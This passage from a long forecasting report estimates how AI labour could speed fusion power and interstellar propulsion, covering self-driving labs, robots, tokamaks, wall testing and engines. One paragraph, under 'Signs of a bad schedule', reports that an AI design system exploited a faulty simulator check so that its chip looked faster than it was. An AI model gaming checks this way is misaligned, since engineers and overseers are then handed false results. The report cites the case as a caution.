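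Adesiji and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of such laboratories, with 63 comparisons to other methods. At the median, the laboratories needed one sixth as many experiments to reach a given result, and the saving tended to grow with the number of variables to adjust. But most of the studies compared them with choosing experiments at random, so the gain over a human expert is probably smaller. Most also replayed old data instead of running new experiments. The figure applies to searches with a clear target, such as the composition with the highest conductivity. It is a reasonable allowance for finding a bearing material but is little help in estimating how often a complete pump will need a redesign.

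Throughput figures need similar care because, as Hebenstreit and colleagues note, robots gain most of their speed by working in parallel and without breaks. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that laboratories publishing such figures also report how many devices run in parallel, the overhead from failed attempts and retries, and how long a batch takes, which is the figure a schedule needs.

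These laboratories also have to interpret their results correctly. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that an autonomous laboratory had made 43 new materials, and the journal later published a correction. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that the laboratory made compounds it had aimed for, but that its discovery of 43 new materials is not settled. It argues that automation increases the need for people to identify materials correctly, check that they are new and repeat the work independently. A schedule that counts only the time to make samples omits the time for these checks.

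When AI designs a chip, checking the design can take most of the machine time. Cui and colleagues had an AI model add three sets of new instructions to a processor. The model needed one to six attempts for each set, at a cost of $5 to $46. To check two of the designs, the team used 28 machines with 1,024 processor cores. Comparing the new processor's behaviour with that of a trusted reference took between half and two thirds of all machine time, and generating the tests took another quarter to a third. The team could keep the delay short by adding computers, because thousands of simulated tests can run side by side, whereas a fusion team with one reactor has to run its tests one after another.

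An AI agent also has to learn from test results. Hur and Lee describe a 2025 study that randomly swapped experimental results before giving them to AI agents of the time. The agents often chose the same next experiments anyway, so they made little use of the results. AGI would by definition do better, but an agent that didn't use its results would gain nothing from more rounds.

### What robots can do in late 2026

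Whether a schedule belongs to Case 1 or Case 2 depends largely on whether robots can do the technicians' work. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind tried the model on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Compared with an earlier baseline, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher, depending on the type of task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster.

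In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but as 凤凰网 points out, Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covered, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. Pipetting and sorting parts are real laboratory and workshop jobs, so this is progress towards Case 2. But a robot that gets each step right 96% of the time has only a 13% chance of finishing 50 steps without an error, so it can assemble an engine only if it can notice and undo most of its mistakes.

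General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), each model got five practice attempts at each task and could write notes and code for itself. It then controlled a simulated humanoid in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra played every melody on a toy piano and fitted every part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. No model could reliably load a dishwasher: only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts. None ever got all the laundry into a washing machine. Because the robot was simulated, the test did not include worn joints or failing motors.

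Robot control has improved very quickly in recent months. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control software, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. If that pace holds, Playground expects that within a year the best system will finish 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, with each task taking minutes and costing about $12. However, three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and robots are still slow.

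Robot hardware may also limit what better software can do. According to figures quoted in Inference Magazine, an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2, an old design, could carry 9. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one Unitree robot hand has 94 sensors. A reader of the essay replied that people learn to operate almost any remote-controlled robot within hours, so a truly powerful AI should manage at least as well with existing robots. That seems right for many jobs, and the models in Artificial Analysis' test learned some of their tasks from five attempts. But some work needs a stronger or more sensitive hand than anyone has built, and developing one would take its own test rounds.

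As of December 2026, robots can do some laboratory tasks, but technicians still have to do much of the rest. A schedule starting today would have to use the Case 1 values for construction, with b perhaps between 1 and 3.

### Signs of a bad schedule

A schedule is suspect if it relies on a simulator outside its tested range. Cui and colleagues had an AI model tune a fast processor simulator to match a more detailed design, using a set of small programs. Only one of those programs was too large to fit in the processor's instruction cache, a small, fast memory, so good agreement on the rest was little evidence of how well the simulator would handle large programs. The equivalent for an engine would be using a plasma model that matches small reactors to predict the behavior of a much larger one.

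AI makes this problem worse, because a system that searches through huge numbers of designs will also find ones that score well only because of the simulator's mistakes. In an earlier chip project that Cui and colleagues describe, Google's AlphaEvolve system found a faulty check that let it drop some memory traffic, so its design looked faster than it was. A good schedule includes regular physical tests to catch such errors and counts those tests in n.

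Some schedules also make no allowance for failed tests. A sensor may break, or a leak may ruin the run before it produces useful data. If this happens in one attempt out of four, each round of the pump programme needs 1.33 attempts on average. The team has to rebuild the pump for each repeat, so the total rises from 5.1 to 6.8 years. AI may prevent some of these failures, but a forecaster who sets the failure rate at zero should have evidence from similar equipment.

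Finally, a schedule may assume test facilities that do not exist. Suppose the pump needs a liquid-metal test loop that would ordinarily take 18 months to build. If no useful work can happen until the loop is ready, it adds six months to the schedule when construction is three times as fast, and could add the full 18 in Case 1. The team can avoid this delay by building the loop while it tests bearing materials, provided it already knows how large the pump will be. If the first bearings turn out to need a bigger pump, the team may have to rebuild the loop.

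## Fusion: plasma control, materials and reactor construction

A fusion power plant on the ground can be heavy, draw on the grid to start up and stop for repairs, but a spacecraft's fusion drive has to be light. Bringing a kilogram to a tenth of light speed takes 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, so a craft that accelerates for ten years needs at least 1.4 megawatts per kilogram, before any losses. ITER, the largest fusion experiment, now under construction in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from a machine that weighs about 23,000 tonnes, or roughly 22 watts per kilogram. The spacecraft needs about 65,000 times as much power per kilogram, whatever its rocket design.

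A power plant counts as mature here once it has delivered net electricity, made its own fuel and operated for the full rated life of an inner wall. The spacecraft device counts as mature once a full-scale version has passed its endurance tests and worked in space.

### Fusion conditions and the best results so far

Atomic nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires extreme heat. Even the easiest fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, has to be hotter than 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Physicists measure how close a plasma is to producing useful energy with the triple product:

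triple product = n × T × τ

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre and T is their temperature. The energy confinement time, τ, is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how n, T and τ relate to the energy gain Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel.

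Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, lists the values for dozens of machines. Most of the leading ones are tokamaks, doughnut-shaped chambers in which magnets keep the plasma away from the walls. In 2021 JET, a European tokamak in Britain, held 8.5 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre at 11 kiloelectronvolts (about 130 million °C) with a confinement time of 0.23 seconds. Multiplying these gives a triple product of about 2.2 × 10²⁰. SPARC, a tokamak that the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, should reach 6.2 × 10²¹, nearly thirty times as much.

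A high triple product does not guarantee a high gain, because high density can make up for a short confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for a low temperature. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, achieved a triple product above 10²¹, but its fuel was at only 2.6 kiloelectronvolts, too cold for a gain of 1.

| Machine | How it holds the fuel | Fusion output | Q |
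|---|---|---|---|
| JET, 1997 | Magnets | 16 megawatts, briefly | 0.67 |
| JET, 2023 | Magnets | 69 megajoules | 0.37 |
| National Ignition Facility, 2022 | Lasers | 3.15 megajoules | 1.5 |
| National Ignition Facility, 2025 | Lasers | 8.6 megajoules | 4.13 |
| SPARC, design | Magnets | 50–100 megawatts | above 10 |
| ITER, design | Magnets | 500 megawatts | 10 |

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires lasers at a capsule of fuel, which implodes and burns before it can fly apart. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, the record shot repeated a target design that had earlier reached a gain of only 2.4. The laboratory credits the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery, which means that much of it came from manufacturing.

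Even a gain (Q) of 4 is far below what a power plant needs. Suppose a plant turns heat into electricity at 40% efficiency, and its heaters deliver 40% of the electricity they use to the plasma. Each megawatt of heating then takes 2.5 megawatts of electricity, and the plant recovers 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts. It needs a Q of about 5.3 just to run its own heaters. NIF's lasers are much less efficient, drawing around 300 megajoules from the grid for a shot that released 8.6 megajoules.

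### Where the machines stand in late 2026

SPARC is the large magnetic fusion machine closest to a gain above 1. It was almost 80% complete in mid-2026, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*. OODA Loop's *Commonwealth Fusion installs first of 18 magnets in SPARC reactor* gives 2027 as the target for first plasma. SPARC's main novelty is its superconducting magnets, which work at relatively high temperatures and produce fields strong enough for a smaller machine to confine the plasma well. Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, reports that engineers proved a large prototype magnet in 2021 and a pulsed one in 2024. By August 2026 they had tested 13 of the main production magnets and found them nearly identical. The company has therefore removed one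 of its largest risks, but this took several years of building and testing.

SPARC will not generate electricity. Its successor, ARC, is a power plant in Virginia that should deliver about 400 megawatts to the grid in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems has finished only a preconceptual design for ARC.

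ITER is larger and slower. Its builders installed the seventh of the reactor's nine sections on 25 and 26 November and expect to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027 (Luo, 2026, *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*). They then have to weld the sections into a ring. *In pictures* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the sixth section was installed almost six months early, but Wurzel and Hsu project that ITER will reach full performance in 2039.

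Helion, a company in Washington State, has the earliest target date for supplying electricity. Its machines fire two rings of plasma into each other and compress them with magnets. *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion* (Hua, 2026) reports that Helion's seventh prototype, Polaris, reached 150 million °C and produced measurable fusion from deuterium and tritium. Helion has promised that its next machine, Orion, will supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts by 2029 (*Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, Scientific American). The expanding plasma should drive current directly through surrounding coils. If Helion recovers 95% of the energy it puts in this way, as it hopes, fusion only has to make up the remaining 5%.

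There are reasons to doubt Helion's date. The company once projected net electricity by 2024, and no published result confirms that Polaris has produced any. John Slough, the physicist whose research led to the company, thinks such violent collisions will make the plasma lose its magnetic field before enough fusion happens. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, replies that the pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow. A measurement of net energy from Polaris would largely settle the matter.

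Laser and pulsed-power fusion are at an earlier stage as energy sources. In February, NIF's director, Brunton (2026), reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the facility's optics was forcing a temporary limit on its laser energy. In April, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) approved a project to raise that energy. Pacific Fusion, a commercial rival, broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico in August (NNSA, 2026).

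### Learned controllers and fast simulators

AI's clearest contributions to fusion so far are in controlling and simulating plasmas. A tokamak's plasma can drift into the wall within milliseconds, so a controller has to adjust the magnets continuously. Each adjustment also has several effects. More current, for example, lets a plasma store more heat but can bring it closer to instability.

Engineers traditionally tune separate controllers for each planned experiment. With reinforcement learning, they can train one neural network to control many experiments. The network receives the state of a simulated plasma and a set of targets, then makes a small change to the magnets, heating or fuel supply. The simulator calculates the effect, and a scoring rule rewards the network for bringing the plasma closer to all the targets. After many thousands of simulated experiments, engineers stop training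 the network and use it as the controller.

In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained such a network on a simulated plasma the size of ITER's. The network controlled the stored heat and a measure of stability together by adjusting the plasma's current, heating and shape. Training was limited to 4,000 simulated runs of 200 seconds each, or just over nine days of plasma time in total. A real machine running 20 such pulses a day would need 200 operating days to complete them.

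The frozen network then responded sensibly when the team gave it a false reading of the stored heat, and it kept control when they replaced the simulator's physics with different models. These results are encouraging for a machine nobody has run yet, but the tests used only simulators and left out the delays of real magnets and heaters.

Starting a plasma is harder than holding one steady. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained one network to take a simulated plasma in EAST, a Chinese tokamak, from a small plasma against the inner wall to a full-sized one whose exhaust goes to dedicated plates. Across 1,024 different targets, the network made the transition in 86% of cases and held the new shape to the end in 58%. At the highest currents it held the shape in only 28%, possibly because the machine cannot reach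 many of those targets without extra heating. Designers can use such results to reject bad plans before booking time on the real tokamak.

Learned control also works on hardware. Adishchev and colleagues list demonstrations of magnetic control on five machines in Switzerland, the United States and China, and demonstrations of control over other quantities on KSTAR in South Korea. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller for the American tokamak DIII-D that works directly from raw magnetic signals, skipping the usual step of calculating the plasma's shape first.

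Fast simulators could save more, because confinement depends largely on turbulence, which takes a lot of computation to simulate. The standard equation describes particles in three dimensions of space and two of velocity. According to *GKFieldFlow* (2026), a single simulation typically takes hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. Older approximations leave out some interactions between eddies and become less accurate when the plasma is close to instability or strongly heated, which is when designers most need them.

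Neural networks can instead learn from finished simulations. Paischer, Galletti and colleagues (2025) built *GyroSwin*, a network that models all five dimensions. *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that it runs each step several orders of magnitude faster. If a 300-hour calculation ran a thousand times faster, it would take 18 minutes. Conventional theory is also improving. Gayoung Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reports that Swiss physicists can now predict how much heating a plasma needs to enter its better-insulated state, a threshold that had puzzled researchers since 1982.

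All this shortens design and reduces the number of failed experiments. In the schedule formula from the previous section, it raises a and can lower n, but it does not shorten the time a wall has to spend under neutron bombardment.

### From a full-power plasma to a working plant

The next unknown on the critical path is how a plasma behaves when it mostly heats itself. Each deuterium-tritium reaction releases a neutron, which carries 80% of the energy out of the plasma, and a helium nucleus, which leaves the other 20% behind as heat. The helium supplied about 7% of the heating at JET's gain of 0.37, but it would supply two thirds at a gain of 10, leaving operators in direct control of only the remaining third. Simulations of such a plasma can't yet be checked against tokamak data, which SPARC should be the first to provide.

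The heat also has to leave the reactor without melting its components. In a plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power and a gain of 10, the helium and the heaters together put 300 megawatts into the plasma. This heat flows out along magnetic field lines onto narrow strips of the exhaust plates. If there are two strips, each 30 metres long and 5 centimetres wide, they receive 100 megawatts per square metre, but water-cooled tungsten can withstand only about 10 continuously. Operators therefore have to make the plasma's edge radiate nine tenths of the heat as light before it reaches the plates, usually by adding a gas such as neon, without cooling the core. AI could use simulations to search quickly for good ways to do this, but the plates would still need endurance tests.

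Fuel supply is another difficulty. The same plant would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running, but the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. Tritium decays with a half-life of 12 years, so nobody can stockpile it for long. A plant has to breed its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which produces tritium when it absorbs neutrons. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so without extra neutrons, every one would have to produce a replacement nucleus. Designers add lead or beryllium, which can release two neutrons for each one absorbed, and typically aim to make 5–15% more tritium than the plant burns. A plant that made 5% less than it burned would fall short by almost 3 kilograms a year.

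Commonwealth Fusion Systems says that demonstrating tritium breeding is a critical part of its plans for ARC. It will test the technology at LIBRTI, a British facility, after becoming the facility's first international partner in July (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme*, 2026). Such tests can show how much tritium a sample of blanket makes, but only a complete plant can show whether enough of it comes back out through the pipes, pumps and filters.

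Robots may help most with construction. ITER's seventh section weighed nearly 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear and had to fit between two others with about 5 centimetres to spare on each side. The lift took 24 hours, but it came about four months after the sixth. If preparation and inspection filled most of that time, speeding them up could save far more time than a faster crane.

### How long neutron damage takes to test

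Neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion hit the inner wall hard enough to knock atoms out of place. Engineers measure the dose in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times each atom has been knocked out of its position in the crystal. Most displaced atoms soon settle into a vacant position, but the few defects that remain accumulate and make the metal swell or become brittle. The neutrons also react with some atoms to produce helium, which collects in bubbles and weakens the metal further.

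A neutron load of 1 megawatt per square metre causes roughly 10 displacements per atom (dpa) in steel over a year of continuous running. A compact plant with twice that load would cause 20 dpa a year, so its wall would need a material that survives 100 dpa to last five years.

No existing source can test a material to that dose with the right neutrons. Fission reactors reach similar damage rates but produce far less helium in steel. IFMIF-DONES, a facility that European partners are building near Granada in Spain, will fire deuterium nuclei into flowing lithium to make neutrons with energies close to those of fusion. Its design calls for very roughly 10 to 20 dpa per year of full-power running, in a space of well under a litre. The minimum test time is:

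test time = dose / (damage rate × share of the year in operation)

At 15 dpa a year and 70% availability, a wall takes about nine and a half years to reach 100 dpa (100 / (15 × 0.7)). The table compares this with what a plant could achieve with a less durable wall, assuming each replacement takes four months.

| Rated dose of the wall | Test time at the source | Wall life in the plant | Most of the year the plant can run |
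|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dpa | 1.9 years | 1 year | 75% |
| 50 dpa | 4.8 years | 2.5 years | 88% |
| 100 dpa | 9.5 years | 5 years | 94% |

A replaceable wall is the cheapest way to avoid a ten-year wait. Engineers could open the plant with a wall rated for 20 dpa, accept losing a quarter of its output to replacements, and test samples of better materials inside. The plant would soon become a better test facility than the test source, because its wall is damaged faster than the source's samples. Case 2's robots could replace the wall in one month instead of four, which would reduce the lost output to 8%. The remaining risk is that the wall fails early and contaminates the machine.

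With ten test sources, researchers could test ten times as many alloys, so they would not have to start over if one failed after six years. Only a more intense source, however, would shorten the test. Adding a second beam, as engineers planned for an earlier version of the facility, would roughly halve the time, but it would require another large accelerator and make the target harder to cool.

Ion beams are far quicker. An accelerator that fires heavy ions at steel can do 0.001 dpa a second, reaching 100 dpa in 28 hours, and researchers can inject helium at the same time. However, the ions penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre, too little for an ordinary strength test. The defects also have less time to move and heal, because the damage builds up at more than a thousand times the normal rate. Ion beams are therefore good for rejecting weak materials, but engineers would still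 have to check the fast results against some samples exposed to real fusion neutrons before approving a material. Better physics from Case 3's AI might make a check at 20 dpa enough.

A different fuel could remove most of the problem. Deuterium and helium-3 fuse into charged particles, and nearly all the neutrons come from side reactions between deuterium nuclei. If neutrons carried 5% of the energy instead of 80%, the same wall might last about 16 times as long. But Scientific American puts the required temperature at about 200 million °C, and helium-3 is extremely scarce. Helion plans to get it from decaying tritium. Slough considers this fuel implausible in Helion's design, and a group led by Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics argues that the company's analysis greatly understates the difficulty of keeping the nuclei hotter than the electrons. Using this fuel in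 a power plant would save a few years of wall testing but might add many more years of work on plasma control.

The trade looks better for a spacecraft. Magnets can steer charged particles but not neutrons, and any energy the structure absorbs becomes waste heat. If the structure absorbed 1% of the required power, the craft would have to shed 14 kilowatts per kilogram of its mass. Tritium is also a poor fuel for braking at the destination, because all but about 9% of it would decay into helium-3 during a 42-year voyage.

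### Estimates for both targets

The power plant estimate starts when a machine like SPARC has reached its planned gain. If AGI arrives sooner, the wait for that result comes on top. Each further round is a complete plant or a major rebuild, which would ordinarily take 3 years to design, 4 to build and 1.5 to test (with a range of 1 to 2). AI makes the design work 100 times as fast in every case. At the end, one wall has to run to its rated dose, which takes 2.5 years for a 50-dpa wall and between 1 and 5 for the others in the table. Nothing speeds up that last run. For Case 1, with three rounds and construction twice as fast as today, the formula gives:

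3 × (3/100 + 4/2 + 1.5) + 2.5 = 13.1 years

Without any speed-up, the same programme would take 28 years.

For the spacecraft device, the number of rounds depends on how much each prototype improves on the last. Tokamaks offer a rough precedent. In Wurzel and Hsu's tables, the record triple product rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and the mid-1990s across eight machines, an average of about 4.5-fold from one machine to the next. Power per kilogram has to rise 65,000-fold from ITER's level, which takes seven steps of about fivefold, ten of threefold or five of tenfold. These prototypes can be smaller than power plants, so each gets 2 years of design, 2 of construction and 1 of testing (0.5 to 2). The final endurance and space tests take 3 years (1 to 10).

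| Target | Case | Rounds | Speed-up in construction | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 1 | 3 (2–4) | 2 (1–3) | 13 years | 6–29 years |
| Power plant | 2 | 2 (1–3) | 5 (3–10) | 7 years | 2–15 years |
| Power plant | 3 | 1 (1–2) | 5 (3–10) | 5 years | 2–12 years |
| Spacecraft device | 1 | 7 (5–10) | 2 (1–3) | 17 years | 7–50 years |
| Spacecraft device | 2 | 5 (4–8) | 5 (3–10) | 10 years | 4–31 years |
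| Spacecraft device | 3 | 3 (2–6) | 5 (3–10) | 7 years | 2–26 years |

Each end of a range combines all the favourable or all the unfavourable inputs, so if the inputs are right, the true answer is more likely to fall near the middle. The inputs are judgements, and the number of rounds matters most. Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects ARC to supply the grid within about six years without AGI. Case 1 takes longer, at 13 years, mostly because it assumes that the first plant will need two successors or major rebuilds. If ARC needs neither, the Case 1 estimate drops to six years, including the full life of a wall. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that a pilot plant in the 2030s is feasible. But a pilot plant can succeed while its wall or tritium supply still needs work.

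The spacecraft estimates are much less well supported. The central estimate for Case 3 assumes that each prototype delivers about 40 times as much power per kilogram as the one before, and nobody has shown that any design can reach the final figure. ITER may also be too heavy a starting point, because its designers had no reason to save weight. On the other hand, the tokamak records came only about four years apart because different teams were building their machines at the same time. A single programme could save similar time by overlapping its rounds.

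SPARC will provide the first test of these estimates. If it reaches a gain of 10 within about a year of first plasma and its exhaust plates survive, three further rounds will look like too many and the power plant estimates should fall. If it needs a major rebuild to do so, the upper half of each range becomes more likely. Progress on the spacecraft device should be judged by net power per kilogram in successive prototypes. If two consecutive generations designed by AGI each improve it less than threefold, even ten rounds will be too few.

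## Advanced propulsion: engines, sails and flight tests

A fusion-powered starship needs an engine that turns the fusion energy into thrust, but some engines do not use fusion. The candidates range from fission rockets, which ran on test stands in the 1960s, to antimatter rockets, which no one has built.

### What the rocket equation rules out

Extra propellant is a poor substitute for faster exhaust because the speed a rocket gains, Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁), grows only with the logarithm of its mass ratio (m₀/m₁). A rocket with a mass ratio of 10 gains 2.3 times its exhaust speed, and raising the ratio to 100 only doubles the gain.

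Hydrogen and oxygen leave an engine at about 4.4 kilometres a second. To reach just 1% of light speed with them:

1. The change in speed is 2,998 kilometres a second, or 681 times the exhaust speed.
2. The mass ratio is therefore e⁶⁸¹, or about 10²⁹⁶.
3. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so it would not hold enough propellant even if the empty craft weighed as little as one atom.

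At 3% of light speed, the mass ratio is about 10⁸⁸⁸. Dropping empty tanks on the way doesn't help much, because the mass ratios of successive stages multiply and their product still has to satisfy the rocket equation.

Stopping at the destination doubles the required change in speed, which squares the mass ratio. With an exhaust speed of 10,000 kilometres a second, a craft needs a mass ratio of about 20 to reach a tenth of light speed, and about 400 to reach that speed and then stop.

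The technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the table are judgements based on Mankins's definitions, except the one for sails. The sail TRL comes from *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (Benford, 2026), an account of Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded project to send tiny probes to the nearest stars.

| Engine | Exhaust speed, km/s | Top speed at a mass ratio of 100 | TRL | Hardest unproven step |
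|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 4.4 | 20 km/s | 9 | None |
| Nuclear thermal | 7–8 | 37 km/s | 5–6 | Hours of firing and dozens of restarts in space |
| Nuclear electric | 30–70 | 140–320 km/s | 4–5 | A powerful reactor with light radiators |
| Laser-driven sail | No exhaust | 60,000 km/s, by design | 2 | The laser array |
| Fusion rocket | About 10,000 | 46,000 km/s | 2 | A fusion drive with enough power per kilogram |
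| Antimatter rocket | About 100,000 | Over half of light speed, in principle | 1–2 | Making and storing grams of antimatter |

### Fission engines

A nuclear thermal rocket pumps hydrogen through a hot reactor and out of a nozzle. The United States worked on one from 1955 to 1973 under Project Rover, and its NERVA programme turned the reactors into engines. *Experience Gained from the Space Nuclear Rocket Program (Rover)* (Koenig, 1986) puts the cost at about $1.5 billion.

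The first reactor, Kiwi-A, ran for five minutes in 1959, and vibrations damaged its graphite core. The third, tested more than a year later, still suffered structural damage, and in December 1961 a hydrogen leak ended the first run of a new series after 30 seconds. By the end of the decade, one reactor had run for 62 minutes at 1,100 megawatts, another had peaked at 4,080 megawatts, and a prototype engine had started 28 times in simulated space conditions. Engineers never got to show that an engine could run for ten hours, with up to 60 starts and 99.5% reliability.

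No nuclear thermal engine has flown. The government cancelled Rover's flight tests in 1963, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023). The rest of the programme ended ten years later, after planners found chemical rockets cheaper for the last mission its supporters had proposed. The project had taken about 14 years to get a flight-like engine onto a test stand. AI could now design such an engine faster, but it could not consult all the old results, because much of the data was destroyed after declassification, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which led the reactor work. The laboratory also warns that surprises are certain in programmes this advanced, which is a reason to allow for more test rounds than planned.

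In 2023 NASA and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced a new attempt called DRACO, with a flight planned for 2027. The Space Review describes it as a "flying test stand" that would have stayed in Earth orbit and barely manoeuvred. DARPA withdrew in 2025. Its deputy director, Rob McHenry, gave three reasons, according to The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power*: cheaper launches had made the engine less valuable, the project lacked facilities for ground tests, and its planners had probably underestimated the risks of launching a reactor. Some hardware work continued, and in 2025 NASA ran more than 100 tests of propellant flow through a full-scale reactor unit with no nuclear fuel in it and found no destructive vibrations. Engineers can therefore check for at least one of Kiwi's faults without a radioactive test.

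Even a perfect nuclear thermal rocket would take about 34,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri at 37 kilometres a second, so the technology isn't on the critical path to a starship.

Nuclear electric propulsion uses a reactor's electricity to accelerate charged atoms to much higher speeds, but the thrust is tiny. DARPA's *Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations* puts the thrust-to-weight ratio of a nuclear thermal rocket at around 10,000 times that of electric propulsion. Solar-powered electric thrusters have flown for decades, but the United States has put only one reactor in space, in 1965.

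The next should be Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a 12,000-kilogram craft that NASA wants to launch towards Mars in late 2028. NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom* lists a reactor system that supplies 20 kilowatts of electricity and a 12-kilowatt thruster. On 24 November NASA (2026) announced that it had settled key elements of the design. According to Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026), the reactor will sit closer to the rest of the craft than early drawings showed, but its power output, its running time and the number of radiator panels are still undecided.

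In October, World Nuclear News' *NASA, DOE join forces for 'new era' of space technologies* (2026) still described a reactor that would power the thrusters all the way to Mars. Jspace News reports a newer plan in which the reactor starts after the craft leaves Earth orbit, runs for a while and shuts down. Solar arrays then power the cruise, and the reactor restarts at Mars. The flight should show that a reactor can start, stop and restart in deep space, but not that it can drive an engine for years.

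A 12-kilowatt thruster of this type produces roughly 0.6 newtons of thrust, which would change the craft's speed by about 1.6 kilometres a second in a year of continuous firing. The reactor supplies 1.7 watts per kilogram of spacecraft, and a starship that accelerates for ten years needs more than 800,000 times as much.

Freedom also has to launch when Mars is in the right position, which happens only every 26 months. If it misses the 2028 window, AI labour can't bring the next one forward. An interstellar test flight that doesn't need to meet a planet would avoid this wait.

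The Space Review also cites a report for Idaho National Laboratory which found that the United States had spent nearly $20 billion on space nuclear programmes with few results. Bhavya Lal, a former NASA official who co-wrote the report, blames a lack of missions that needed the technology, rather than a lack of scientific knowledge, money or people. If she is right, the slow progress in the six decades since the first American space reactor is a poor guide to how hard the next one will be to build.

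### Laser-driven sails

A sail carries no propellant, so the rocket equation doesn't apply to it. Light reflecting off the sail pushes it with a force of 2P/c, where P is the power of the beam and c is the speed of light. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) describes a design in which 100 million small lasers on the ground would send about 100 gigawatts of light at a sail 5 metres wide and less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Caltech's *Lightsail Project* gives the target speed as about 20% of light speed.

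The beam would push with about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. Reaching a fifth of light speed in the planned ten minutes requires an acceleration 10,000 times that of gravity on Earth, so the sail and its instruments must weigh less than 7 grams. By the end of the push, the craft would be 18 million kilometres away. Light takes a minute to cross that distance, but a sail can veer off the beam within milliseconds, so operators on the ground can't correct its course in time. The sail's shape or surface has to bring it back to the centre of the beam automatically.

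Benford led Starshot's sail team for several years, so he is not a neutral judge, but he acknowledges how little hardware exists. The laser array's required size and power are about 100,000 times beyond today's technology, and lasers would have to cost a few cents per watt instead of many dollars. He thinks the first phase of research, which cost an estimated $25 million, found credible solutions to the main problems on paper. The project has been on hold since 2024. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that the project's funding and large meetings have stopped, and quotes the project's director as saying he is trying to pass parts of the work to others. Benford objects that the project has not failed or been cancelled, but he agrees that the next phase needs experiments, which nobody has committed to fund.

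Sail experiments so far have been small. Benford describes a carbon cone, 5 centimetres wide and weighing 0.056 grams, that stayed centred on a microwave beam. Benford also describes later tests of flat surfaces with fine gratings that redirect light to push the sail back into place. In early 2025 a Caltech group measured the pressure of laser light on a silicon nitride membrane only 40 micrometres wide. Researchers in Delft and at Brown University made a reflective silicon nitride membrane 6 centimetres across, but a full sail would have more than 5,000 times its area.

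Slower sails can carry much more. Benford reports that in a system designed for the lowest cost, speed falls with the fourth root of mass. At a tenth of light speed instead of a fifth, a probe could be 16 times as heavy, or around 100 grams. The extra mass would help it send data home, which may be its hardest job. Starshot aims to return 100 kilobytes from the target star, and doing so could take decades.

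### Fusion rockets and antimatter

Project Daedalus, a 1970s study by the British Interplanetary Society, is still the best-known design for a fusion starship. Electron beams would ignite 250 pellets of deuterium and helium-3 every second, and a magnetic field would direct the hot debris backwards at about 10,000 kilometres a second. The two-stage craft would weigh 54,000 tonnes at the start, including 50,000 tonnes of fuel. It would reach 12% of light speed after 3.8 years of thrust and later fly past Barnard's Star without slowing down.

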